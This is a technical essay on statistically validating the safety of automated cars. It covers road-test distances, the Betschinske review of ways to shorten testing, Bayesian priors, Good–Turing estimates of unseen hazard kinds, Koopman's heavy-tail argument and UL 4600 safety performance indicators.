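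The test fleet must meet road conditions in the same proportions as customers will. Suppose a fault makes the car brake only under gantries, on roads that make up 10% of customers' driving but 1% of the test routes. The fleet will then see the problem at a tenth of its real rate. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop summarised the RAND result for crashes as a hundred cars each driving 10,000 miles in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must also drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human-driven fleet. Engineers cannot check the proportion of a condition they have never thought of, but they can reduce the problem by sampling test routes from customers' real journeys instead of designing them.

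Events must also be independent and occur at a steady rate. A fleet that covers 300,000 kilometres on one 50-kilometre loop has driven it 6,000 times. The repetitions provide some evidence about changing weather and traffic, but very little about gantries on other roads.

The system must stay unchanged throughout the test. If engineers alter the software after an event, the distance already driven tested a different version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They see a long run without failure as the only way to gain confidence in the repair from the program's behaviour. Retraining a perception network raises the same problem.

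Finally, a person or a recording system has to recognise the hazardous behaviour when it occurs. If the recording system detects only half of the unintended brakings, the fleet must drive twice as far for the same confidence. Most test cars also have a safety driver who may take over before anything happens. As Kalra and Paddock describe, developers then analyse the incident to judge what the car would have done, so the count of hazardous events depends partly on that analysis.

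### Ten ways to drive less

ISO/TS 5083, a draft technical specification on automated driving, suggests that level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the human to take over, need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues quote this suggestion but note that the usual way of deriving test distance would require an impractically long test for level 3 cars. The rest of the evidence would have to come from something other than distance driven.

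They model the ISO 21448 calculation as a chain of steps from a hazardous behaviour to a test result. They also review ten ways to shorten the road test, each of which changes part of this chain.

| Way of shortening the test | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Decompose the acceptance criterion | Engineers know what share of hazardous events ends in harm |
| Decompose the hazardous behaviour | Each event follows from a more frequent step that engineers can count |
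| Use redundancy | The redundant channels do not fail for shared reasons |
| Accept less certainty | The developer can justify a higher chance of passing a dangerous car |
| Test sequentially | The developer sets the test's two comparison rates strictly enough |
| Use Bayesian statistics | The starting belief has a sound basis |
| Choose difficult routes | Engineers can correct for the extra difficulty |
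| Analyse extreme values | Near misses follow a pattern that extends to the hazardous event |
| Replay old recordings | The recordings match what the new car's sensors would register |
| Test selected scenarios | The scenarios cover real traffic, and the track or simulator is realistic |

Betschinske and colleagues rate each approach on four criteria: whether they can calculate the saving, what threatens the validity of the result, what is still missing before anyone can use the approach, and how much access to the system's internals it needs. They say the ratings are subjective. Accepting less certainty rates badly on validity but well on the other three, since a developer only has to change $\alpha$. Redundancy, sequential testing and decomposing the criterion have no major missing pieces but still lack guidance and practical examples. They conclude from these ratings that nothing fully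 replaces field testing.

**Decomposition.** The saving in the invented braking case came from decomposing the acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 proposes three factors, which in that case might be:

- the chance that another car is close behind when the braking occurs, 0.2;
- the chance that its driver then cannot avoid a collision, 0.1;
- the chance that the collision injures someone, 0.5.

Their product is 0.01. The factors can be multiplied if each is conditional on the one before it and unintended braking is the only behaviour that contributes to the harm. Betschinske and colleagues note that the method does not carry the uncertainty in each factor through to the result.

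Unlisted causes can also make the injury estimate wrong, because the chance that another car is close behind depends on where the braking happens. If engineers estimate that chance from brakings on quiet roads, and an unlisted cause acts mainly on crowded motorways, 0.2 is too low. The developer can count brakings without listing their causes, but converting that count into injuries still relies on knowing them.

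Engineers can also break the hazardous behaviour into steps. Before a car brakes unnecessarily, its software must usually predict a collision that is not going to happen. Most of these false predictions may be too brief to trigger the brakes, so they are more common than unnecessary braking and a fleet can measure their rate sooner. Engineers then multiply that rate by the share of false predictions that lead to braking to estimate how often the car brakes unnecessarily. This works only if a false prediction always comes first, so the calculation would miss a brake command sent by mistake elsewhere in the software. Engineers also need data to estimate the share. Betschinske and colleagues suggest using recordings from earlier cars, but they know of no established method for correcting a figure that differs between systems. The developer would have to show that the new car produces a comparable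 mix of false predictions.

Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the radar and the camera each misread a metal object on the road in 1 encounter out of 1,000, and the car brakes only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million encounters, so engineers could test each sensor against the easier target of 1 in 1,000.

The shadowed drain cover is a counterexample, because it caused errors in both sensors. If the camera is wrong in 1 of 10 cases where the radar is wrong, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Statistical models can include this dependence, but engineers must first estimate how strong it is. Betschinske and colleagues add that a complete second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is rarely economical, so the argument usually applies only to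 parts of the system.

In a sequential test, engineers update the result as the kilometres accumulate. They choose two possible event rates, one acceptable and one not, and calculate how many times more likely the record so far is under one rate than under the other. They stop once this ratio passes an upper or lower threshold. A single event counts against the car but need not end the test, which is the main advantage over the zero-event rule.

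The saving depends heavily on the choice of the two rates. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a 2024 proposal by Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri that sets one rate at the limit and the other above it. The proposed test distinguishes a barely acceptable car from a worse one. It needs less driving, but it no longer guarantees that a car over the limit will usually fail. With properly strict rates, a sequential test can require less driving than the zero-event distance at $\alpha = 0.01$ only if the developer accepts a chance above about 92% of rejecting a car that meets the stricter target.

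The simplest form of simulation feeds old sensor recordings into new software. Engineers can reuse one road test for many software versions if only the software has changed and they have shown that the replay is accurate. If a camera is replaced or moved, the old recordings no longer match what it would have recorded. In 2021 the car-parts maker ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have seen, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details they could use to judge it.

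In scenario-based testing, engineers list the scenarios in which the car will operate, estimate how often each one arises per hour of driving, simulate the car's response, and add up the expected failures. For scenarios $s$ this gives

$$\hat\lambda = \sum_{s \in \text{listed}} (\text{frequency of } s) \times P(\text{failure} \mid s)$$

A scenario that nobody listed adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is, so scenario-based testing is a poor substitute for field testing as evidence about unknown causes, though it is very useful for known ones. Even for listed scenarios, engineers test only some speeds and distances and often assume that the car behaves similarly in between. Betschinske and colleagues note that this is not generally true.

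They think the most valuable research would be on the precursors of hazardous behaviour, such as false predictions and near misses, because measuring them also teaches engineers how the system works. But precursors may not reveal every unlisted cause. Extreme value analysis extrapolates from how close the car came to braking falsely, so it could miss a gantry that triggers full braking without any milder cases first.

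### Why some rates are out of reach

Two 1993 papers examined software whose failure could kill many people at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one. Per hour, this limit is more than two thousand times stricter than the road death rate that Kalra and Paddock use, converted at their speed of 25 miles per hour.

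Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement can also take too long. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this kind to six experimental programs. For one of them, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults cause failures more rarely, so removing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the ratio of total test time to the current average time between failures was 22 after 40 failures and 70 after 130. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

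Redundancy can greatly reduce the estimated risk of failure, but only if the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate a chance of about 1 in 100 million that the system fails in an hour. Without independence, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. One version's failure is therefore evidence that the input is hard and that the next version may fail too.

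Ordinary testing also cannot establish that software versions fail independently at rates this low. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but they actually do so once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the developer would continue to believe an estimated rate that is a thousand times too low.

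The obstacle is the time testing takes. Butler and Finelli allow that a system that receives one input a day could reach their target in about 16 months of testing, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers have no idle time to skip. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard nonetheless recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

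### Evidence from before the test

Most developers already have some evidence about a car before they begin a road test. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that evidence with the test result. They express the earlier evidence as a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to show how little a short test contributes. For an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

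$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. To conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, an observer must more or less believe this before the test starts.

A developer might support that belief by pointing to a method that has always produced good systems. If nothing is known beforehand about the method's success rate, the probability of success in the next project after $n$ successes in $n$ projects is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten therefore leave about an 8% chance that the next system misses its target, even if the projects were truly similar. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with a long test helps, but not dramatically.

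The choice of prior can also shorten a test without new evidence. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the same distance as the zero-event rule. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice meant to carry little information, puts more weight on very low rates, which reduces the multiple from 3.0 to 1.9 at 95%. ISO 21448 allows developers to use knowledge from earlier vehicles, but Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning that knowledge into a prior, and they recommend the flat prior until such a method exists.

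Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem by asking the assessor for a limited statement she can defend, rather than a complete prior. For example, she might state that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is below the acceptable rate $A$. She then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those consistent with her statement.

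For a test with no events, this worst prior is simple. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate the statement allows, and the rest just above $A$, where an unacceptable car has the best chance of getting through. After a distance $\tau$ without an event, the probability that the rate is acceptable is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon\tau}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon\tau} + (1-\theta)e^{-A\tau}}$$

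In the invented braking case, $A$ is one braking per 100,000 kilometres. Let $\varepsilon$ be a tenth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$ needs about 83,000 kilometres without an event to be 95% sure that the car is acceptable. If she starts out 50% sure, she needs about 327,000, which is more than the zero-event rule requires. If she is 95% sure at the start, she needs no test at all. (The zero-event rule limits the chance of passing a bad car, so its 95% has a different meaning and the distances are only roughly comparable.)

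A critic can now see how much of the conclusion comes from driving and how much from the assessor's initial confidence, and can ask what justifies that confidence. The method makes cautious assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it uses $\theta$ as given. If her 90% comes from a hazard analysis that omitted gantries, it may be far too high, and 83,000 kilometres on roads with few gantries will not correct it.

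## Estimating the hazards not yet seen

A test fleet can show how often a car brakes unnecessarily without showing how much of that braking comes from causes nobody has listed. Engineers need to know this share because, even after they fix every cause that appeared during the test, the car will still brake unnecessarily when it meets a new one. The unseen mass is the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet observed, and engineers can estimate it from the events they have already recorded.

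### Counting the kinds that occurred once

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a prototype braking system brakes unintentionally 400 times in 400,000 kilometres. Engineers sort these events into 90 kinds by triggering condition. A few conditions, such as a low sun, caused dozens of events each, but 40 caused only one each.

We can estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by removing each of the 400 recorded events in turn and checking whether the other 399 include another of its kind. For 40 of the events they don't, because each is the only one of its kind in the record. About 10% of further events should therefore be of new kinds.

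The algebra is short. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an event is of kind $i$. The chance that kind $i$ is absent from $n-1$ events is $(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so the expected unseen mass after $n-1$ events is

$$E[U_{n-1}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The chance that kind $i$ occurs exactly once in $n$ events is $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, $f_1$, which is $n$ times the sum above. Therefore

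$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The mismatch between $n$ and $n-1$ hardly matters in a large sample. The derivation assumes that events are independent and that the probabilities stay fixed, but it needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. According to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), the estimator's mean squared error is below $1/n$. For 400 events, the typical error is therefore under 5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be 6% or 14%.

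If the car brakes unnecessarily once every 1,000 kilometres and 10% of these events are of a new kind, an event of a new kind happens once every 10,000 kilometres. The car would still brake unnecessarily that often if the engineers fixed all 90 known causes perfectly. If the acceptance criterion is one unintended braking per 100,000 kilometres, that rate is ten times the limit.

Unseen kinds can make up a larger share of all kinds than of events. An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao gives the number of unseen kinds as roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice. If $f_2$ is 20, about 40 kinds remain unseen. The list would then lack almost a third of all kinds, although they cause only a tenth of the events. Chao's figure is a lower bound, so the list may lack more.

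### What counts as a kind, and how bad it is

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the events. If they merge the 90 kinds into 15 broad ones, such as "metal object" and "glare", perhaps only two singletons remain, and the estimate falls to 0.5%. If they split each kind by weather and time of day, there might be 160 singletons, and the estimate rises to 40%. Merging can never raise the estimate, because a merged kind contains at least two events, so a developer who wants a low figure can always get one by using broader categories.

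A sensible rule is to put two events in the same category if one repair would prevent both. The estimate then approximates the rate of braking that would remain after repairs. The engineers should also define the categories before they see the result.

The estimate also ignores severity. The 40 singletons might all be cases of brief, mild braking, while the unseen kinds include one that brings the car to a sudden stop on a motorway. Engineers could weight each singleton by the harm it causes and use the same algebra to estimate the expected harm from unseen kinds. But if most of that harm comes from very rare, very severe kinds, the sample probably contains none of them and the estimate will usually be far too low.

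In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, compares estimating unseen hazards to learning lottery payouts from a million tickets. The chance of winning the American Powerball grand prize is about 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly omit the prize that matters most.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman is best known in this debate for arguing that cars may have so many very rare problems that fixing the observed ones achieves little. Suppose two cars each brake dangerously once per 100,000 kilometres. Each drives 10 million kilometres, and its engineers then perfectly fix every cause they saw.

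| | Car with ten causes | Car with 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each cause per km | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Total rate per km | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Expected events in the test | 100 | 100 |
| Causes seen | Almost certainly all ten | About 100 |
| Total rate after repairs | Almost certainly zero | 99.9% of the original |
| Good–Turing estimate before repairs | About 0% | About 100% |

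Both cars have about a hundred events, but they are easy to tell apart by their singletons, the events that are the only one of their kind. The ten-cause car has few singletons because it repeats the same mistakes, while almost every event in the other car is a singleton.

If engineers instead fix each cause when it first appears, the expected rate after $T$ kilometres is

$$R(T) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i T}$$

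where $\lambda_i$ is the original rate of cause $i$. The ten-cause car halves its rate in about 690,000 kilometres. The other needs 6.9 billion.

A real car probably has both common and rare causes. If one car had all the causes in the table, it would start with twice the rate of either group alone, and the same test and repairs would cut that rate in half. Another 10 million kilometres of testing would then barely reduce it. The early progress would have come from repairing the ten common causes, so extrapolating it would be a serious mistake.

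Koopman's talk to NASA, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), gave a similar pair of examples, both with one unsafe surprise per million miles. With 100 causes, a billion-mile test would reveal each about ten times. With 100,000 causes, it would reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those would lengthen the interval between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman summarized his position paper from the same year, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, writing that a heavy tail could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by simply driving, failing and fixing.

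Only data can show whether real cars have such a tail. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the NASA slides, and neither the talk nor his later essay gives a measured distribution of surprises. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) comes closest. It fits a power-law formula to recordings of human-driven and automated cars on several continents, including rare safety-critical behaviour, and simulations using the formula gave crash rates consistent with real statistics. But the formula describes how often cars behave in extreme ways, not how many separate causes that behaviour has. The better evidence for a heavy tail is the many very rare faults in conventional software that Littlewood and Strigini cited.

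In the later essay, Koopman concludes that companies cannot catch every rare case and should ask whether they can catch enough. He points to continuing robotaxi incidents as a sign that they have not done so yet. Those incidents are weak evidence for a heavy tail, because a few known problems that persist would also cause continuing incidents, and Koopman reports that retraining sometimes fails to fix a known problem.

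Koopman also assumes in his arithmetic that each repair removes only one cause. He describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction work. An engineer might log a yellow raincoat and a yellow work vest as separate surprises, yet better training data could fix both. If many rare causes share a weakness like this, repairs will progress faster than the table suggests. Koopman allows for this in his 2018 summary, where he expects it to help if developers generalise from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations.

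He also describes surprises made entirely of ordinary parts. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Combinations like this make the number of possible kinds of surprise enormous, and there may be no single repair that covers them.

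*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448. It describes a hypothetical developer who records 100 million miles of road data, simulates 10 billion miles from it, and tests the car for 10 million miles on real roads. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles on average has about a 37% chance of being missing from the recordings and a 90% chance of being missing from the road test. More simulation doesn't help much if it starts from recordings that omit the event. Koopman and Wagner conclude that if the distribution of hazardous scenarios has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones before release might be too expensive to be feasible.

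### Blind-spot mass

A learned component can fail in a situation that its training data included but only a handful of times. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the unseen mass to cover such situations. They divide a system's operating conditions into states $x$, each with probability $P(x)$, and choose a minimum number of examples $\tau$. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of states with fewer examples than that:

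$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_{x:\,N_n(x)<\tau} P(x)$$

Here $N_n(x)$ is the number of examples of state $x$ among $n$ observations. With $\tau = 1$, this is the ordinary unseen mass.

Pal and colleagues tested the measure on data from wearable motion sensors that recognise what a person is doing. They used 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities from their own dataset and 1,533 recordings from two people in a public dataset. They also tested it on the primary diagnosis codes of 275 hospital admissions. With $\tau = 5$, the blind-spot mass was 0.949 for both their own sensor data and the hospital data. They take this agreement as evidence that machine learning systems in general have poor coverage of the conditions they will encounter.

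The agreement is much less impressive than it looks, because the figure depends on how finely they divided the states. In the public dataset, they subdivided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which gave 44 and then 78 observed states. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. In their own dataset, the five activities with listed counts have at least 122 windows each, so none of these would count as blind at $\tau = 5$. The 95% figure appears only after a finer subdivision.

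Pal and colleagues present the measure as a Good–Turing estimate, but they compute the reported figures by setting $P(x)$ equal to the observed share $N_n(x)/n$. This gives any state with no examples a probability of zero, so the calculated total probability of unseen states is always zero. The 95% is the share of existing data that falls into sparsely filled categories. In the hospital data, it means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis category with fewer than five admissions.

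The windows are also far from independent. In the public dataset, each lasts five seconds and overlaps the next by half, so an unusual movement is likely to appear at least twice. A true Good–Turing calculation on these data would therefore include too few singletons and underestimate the unseen mass.

Pal and colleagues also derive what they call an accuracy ceiling. Overall accuracy is the average of accuracy in well-covered states and in blind states, weighted by their probabilities. This is true however the data are divided, and it limits accuracy only if the model does badly in the blind states. A model could do well in a state with three examples if that state resembles one with three hundred. The measure is more useful for deciding what data to collect, because engineers can list the states that contribute most to it.

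### Finding new triggering conditions in lidar data

Someone has to recognise a kind of event before it can be counted. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find conditions that experts had left out. They used recordings made mostly on European highways by four lidar sensors on the roof of a car.

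Experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which others, with probabilities attached. For example, the lidar software was more likely to miss an object hidden behind another. Adee and colleagues learned the probabilities from 80% of the data and searched the other 20% for scenes with an unusual number of outcomes to which the network gave a low probability. The experts then examined these scenes for conditions missing from the network. When they proposed one, Adee and colleagues could add it and check whether fewer scenes looked unusual.

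On average, the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine. To find causes of missed objects, the experts examined 62 scenes and found possible new conditions in 33, including dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer. Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%, so they accepted it. Adding whether a vehicle was parked or moving increased the number, and they rejected it. They could not decide whether driving in towns mattered, because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from towns.

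A low Good–Turing estimate can be misleading, as the list of suggestions shows. The list contains 90 mentions of ten conditions, and only one condition, a divider on the road, has a single mention. The experts had no explanation for 29 of the 62 scenes, yet the formula gives $1/90$, or about 1%, which would suggest that the search was nearly complete. The experts also often named several conditions for one scene, so the mentions are not independent. Eight of the mentions were errors in the data labels, which are not triggering conditions.

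Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still be incomplete after repeated rounds of this process. Traffic density, for instance, might be a proxy for a third factor that causes objects to be missed. They also warn that training and test data are usually highly correlated. A condition that never occurred on the recorded drives would be absent from both sets, so the method could not flag it.

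### When a flat curve is a reason to stop

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds found against the amount of searching. It usually rises steeply and then flattens. Software testing provides records long enough to check whether it is wise to stop searching at that point. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme treats each path through the code as a species, so a fuzzer discovers paths much as an ecologist discovers insect species in a rainforest.

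Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Böhme suggests that a tester might reasonably stop then, since the next new path would take about 15 minutes to find.

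The time since the last discovery would have been a bad guide. It was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though discoveries had become much rarer by then. A month without a new entry in a hazard log may also be luck, so engineers should look at the singletons instead.

Estimates of how many kinds remain are less reliable. Chao's formula gives about 107 undiscovered paths after the first day, but the fuzzer found roughly 300 more over the rest of the week. This is consistent with the estimate being a lower bound, but as a forecast it would have been too low by a factor of nearly three. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing such estimators on artificial programs where the right answer is known, which suggests their reliability is still an open question.

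A curve can also flatten just before a new burst of discoveries. AFL keeps inputs that reached new code and makes variations of them, so one such input can lead to many others that reach more new code. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme extrapolated that the inputs would cover 71.7% of the program's statements after another five minutes, but they covered 83.3%.

Even a good estimate covers only what the search can find. Böhme notes that a net may not catch species smaller than its mesh, and that a fuzzer limited to short inputs cannot find a fault that needs a long one. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a similar problem in simulation, known as the pesticide paradox. If developers fix bugs until the car passes a fixed set of simulations, they have removed only the bugs that those simulations can find. The count of bugs found stops rising, but the car may still fail in situations that differ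 only slightly from the simulated ones.

Repairs during the search can distort the count in the other direction. If engineers fix each cause as soon as they find it, every cause appears only once, and the Good–Turing estimate stays at 100% however few causes are left. They can avoid this by keeping the same software for the whole count. Otherwise, they can track the number of events per kilometre, which should fall as fewer causes remain.

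A falling rate of new entries is good evidence that a search is nearly complete if engineers plot the rate against kilometres driven, sample the roads and weather that customers will meet, keep the categories fixed, and detect rare kinds of event as reliably as common ones. These conditions are unlikely to hold in a hazard workshop, where participants will run out of new ideas whether or not many hazards remain.

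The best check is to change the search and see whether the curve stays flat. Suppose a fleet drives in one city until only 1% of its events are of new kinds, then moves to a second city, where 15 of the first 100 events are new. The estimate may have been right for the first city, but the curve flattened because the fleet had stopped visiting new places. If only one or two of those 100 events had been new, the developer would have much better grounds for thinking that the list covers cities like these, but would still have learned little about mountain roads in winter.

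## UL 4600, hazard logs and feedback from the field

Some causes of dangerous behaviour will first appear after release, however long the developer searches beforehand. ISO 21448 deals with them in its last clause. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, gives them a much larger role. It requires developers to attach measurements to the claims in the safety case, so that they can tell from events on the road if a particular claim is false.

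### An assessment of the argument

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards body, published UL 4600 in April 2020. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of a meeting held a month after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Koopman, the lead technical contributor, said the project was standardizing the safety case rather than the product.

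The standard sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk, as UL explains on its website, and it doesn't require any particular technology. Under the scope of the third edition (UL, 2023), the level of risk that society will accept is a legal and policy question. The developer has to choose a target and defend it. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025), Koopman argues that the car industry's usual target, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too weak. He compares it to choosing food because it isn't poisonous, and says it means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall.

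Developers first assess their own safety case, and then an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, examines it. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, describes the assessor's job as mainly auditing whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessment report covers how far the developer met the standard's requirements but leaves out the contents of the case. Nobody has to publish anything, so an outsider can check little of a company's claim that it conforms to UL 4600.

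The listing for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) shows that the third edition is still current. The edition is 291 pages long, and anyone can read it free online after registering.

### What a developer may leave out

Each clause sets a requirement and follows it with "prompt elements", which are specific matters for the safety case to address. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads that are hard to detect on a newly paved black road. Each prompt is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and some describe pitfalls. Developers can skip prompts that don't apply to their product, but have much less freedom to do so near the mandatory end of the scale.

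The scope section of UL 4600's third edition describes the standard's lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". UL expects design teams to add to the lists, so a team that answered every prompt would still have to search for hazards the lists omit.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement that shows when a claim in the safety case has become false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, went through the standard to find what it demands of SPIs. Some of the demands are much firmer than others:

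| Strength | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Mandated | Build SPIs into the safety case |
| Mandated | Record which version of the product each SPI reading came from |
| Mandated | Reduce the risks that software updates introduce |
| Required | Use SPIs where evidence is difficult to reproduce |
| Required | Consider whether an update to the software calls for changes to the SPIs |
| Highly recommended | Measure the company's safety culture |
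| Highly recommended | Compare early-warning measurements with later losses, and recalibrate them |

Further clauses cover collecting field data, using it to improve the product, and using other data to improve the SPIs. The standard also rules out relying only on lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions after they happen. Developers also need leading indicators, such as the rate at which a sensor misses pedestrians.

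A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to operate), but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. Suppose a driverless taxi service excludes snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so in UL's example the safety case argues that the car can stop safely in its lane, and that such stops will be rare enough for their risk to be acceptable. After release, the developer can check the claim that stops are rare by counting the trips that snow interrupts.

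Other subjects are outside the standard. UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves most of the detail of cybersecurity to other standards. It also doesn't cover whether a human can take over safely. If a car that should never hand over control does so after giving its passenger three seconds' warning, UL 4600 covers the mistaken handover but not whether three seconds is long enough, which is left to other standards.

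### Measurements that can show a claim is false

UL 4600 originally defined SPIs as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and his colleague Aaron Kane thought this definition was so loose that companies could relabel almost any measurement as an SPI. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), they proposed that an SPI must have a measured value, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that becomes false when the value crosses the threshold. Ratiu and colleagues quote this definition as the standard's own, so UL seems to have adopted it.

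Under the narrower definition, how smoothly a car takes corners is usually not an SPI, because rough cornering might go with a higher crash rate or might only annoy the passengers. "Camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" isn't an SPI on its own, because whether that rate is harmless or disastrous depends on what the other sensors detect. The miss rate becomes an SPI when the developer claims that the combined system is safe as long as camera 1 misses no more than 2% of pedestrians.

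Write $m$ for the measured value, $\theta$ for the threshold and $C$ for the claim. If high values are bad, the definition gives

$$m > \theta \;\Rightarrow\; C \text{ is false}$$

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even when its safety performance indicator (SPI) shows no problem, because the SPI detects only some of the ways the claim could fail.

When a claim is about a rate, a single incident doesn't show that the claim is false. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet exactly on that budget has a 39% chance of at least one incident in 50 million kilometres, and about a 1% chance of three or more. A company that counted only these incidents might therefore have to wait for three of them before it had strong evidence of a problem, which is the practical reason for leading indicators.

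### One claim about pedestrians

Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, breaks down the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians. The vehicle detects them, steers around them, and stops if it cannot steer around them. A company running driverless taxis might attach these SPIs, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | The claim is false if the fleet exceeds |
|---|---|
| The taxi avoids pedestrians | 1 collision per 100 million km |
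| It keeps a safe distance from them | 1 entry into a pedestrian's buffer zone per 10,000 km |
| It detects people crossing ahead in time to brake gently | 1 late detection per 10,000 crossings |

To count late detections, the company needs to know when the taxi should have detected someone. After the taxi has recognised a pedestrian, the company's software can go back through the recording and work out how long that person had been in plain view. This method misses anyone the taxi never recognised. The company would learn of such a person only through another sensor, a complaint or a collision.

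In one week, the fleet meets 200,000 people crossing and detects 34 of them late, but nobody is hurt. At the threshold rate, the company would expect 20 late detections, and 34 or more in only about 0.3% of such weeks, so it treats the claim as false.

The engineers don't yet know the cause, but waiting for a repair could be dangerous. If a thousand taxis each drive 300 kilometres a day, they will cover another 12.6 million kilometres with the old software during the six weeks it takes to develop a new version. Ratiu and colleagues list temporary measures such as driving more slowly, keeping the fleet out of certain areas or, at the extreme, grounding it. The company lowers speeds in the two districts where most of the late detections occurred.

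Sixteen of the 34 late detections had the same cause. Each person had been standing beside a wheelie bin on the morning of a rubbish collection, and the software treated the person and the bin as one stationary object until the person stepped into the road. The other 18 late detections had various causes and would have been within the threshold on their own.

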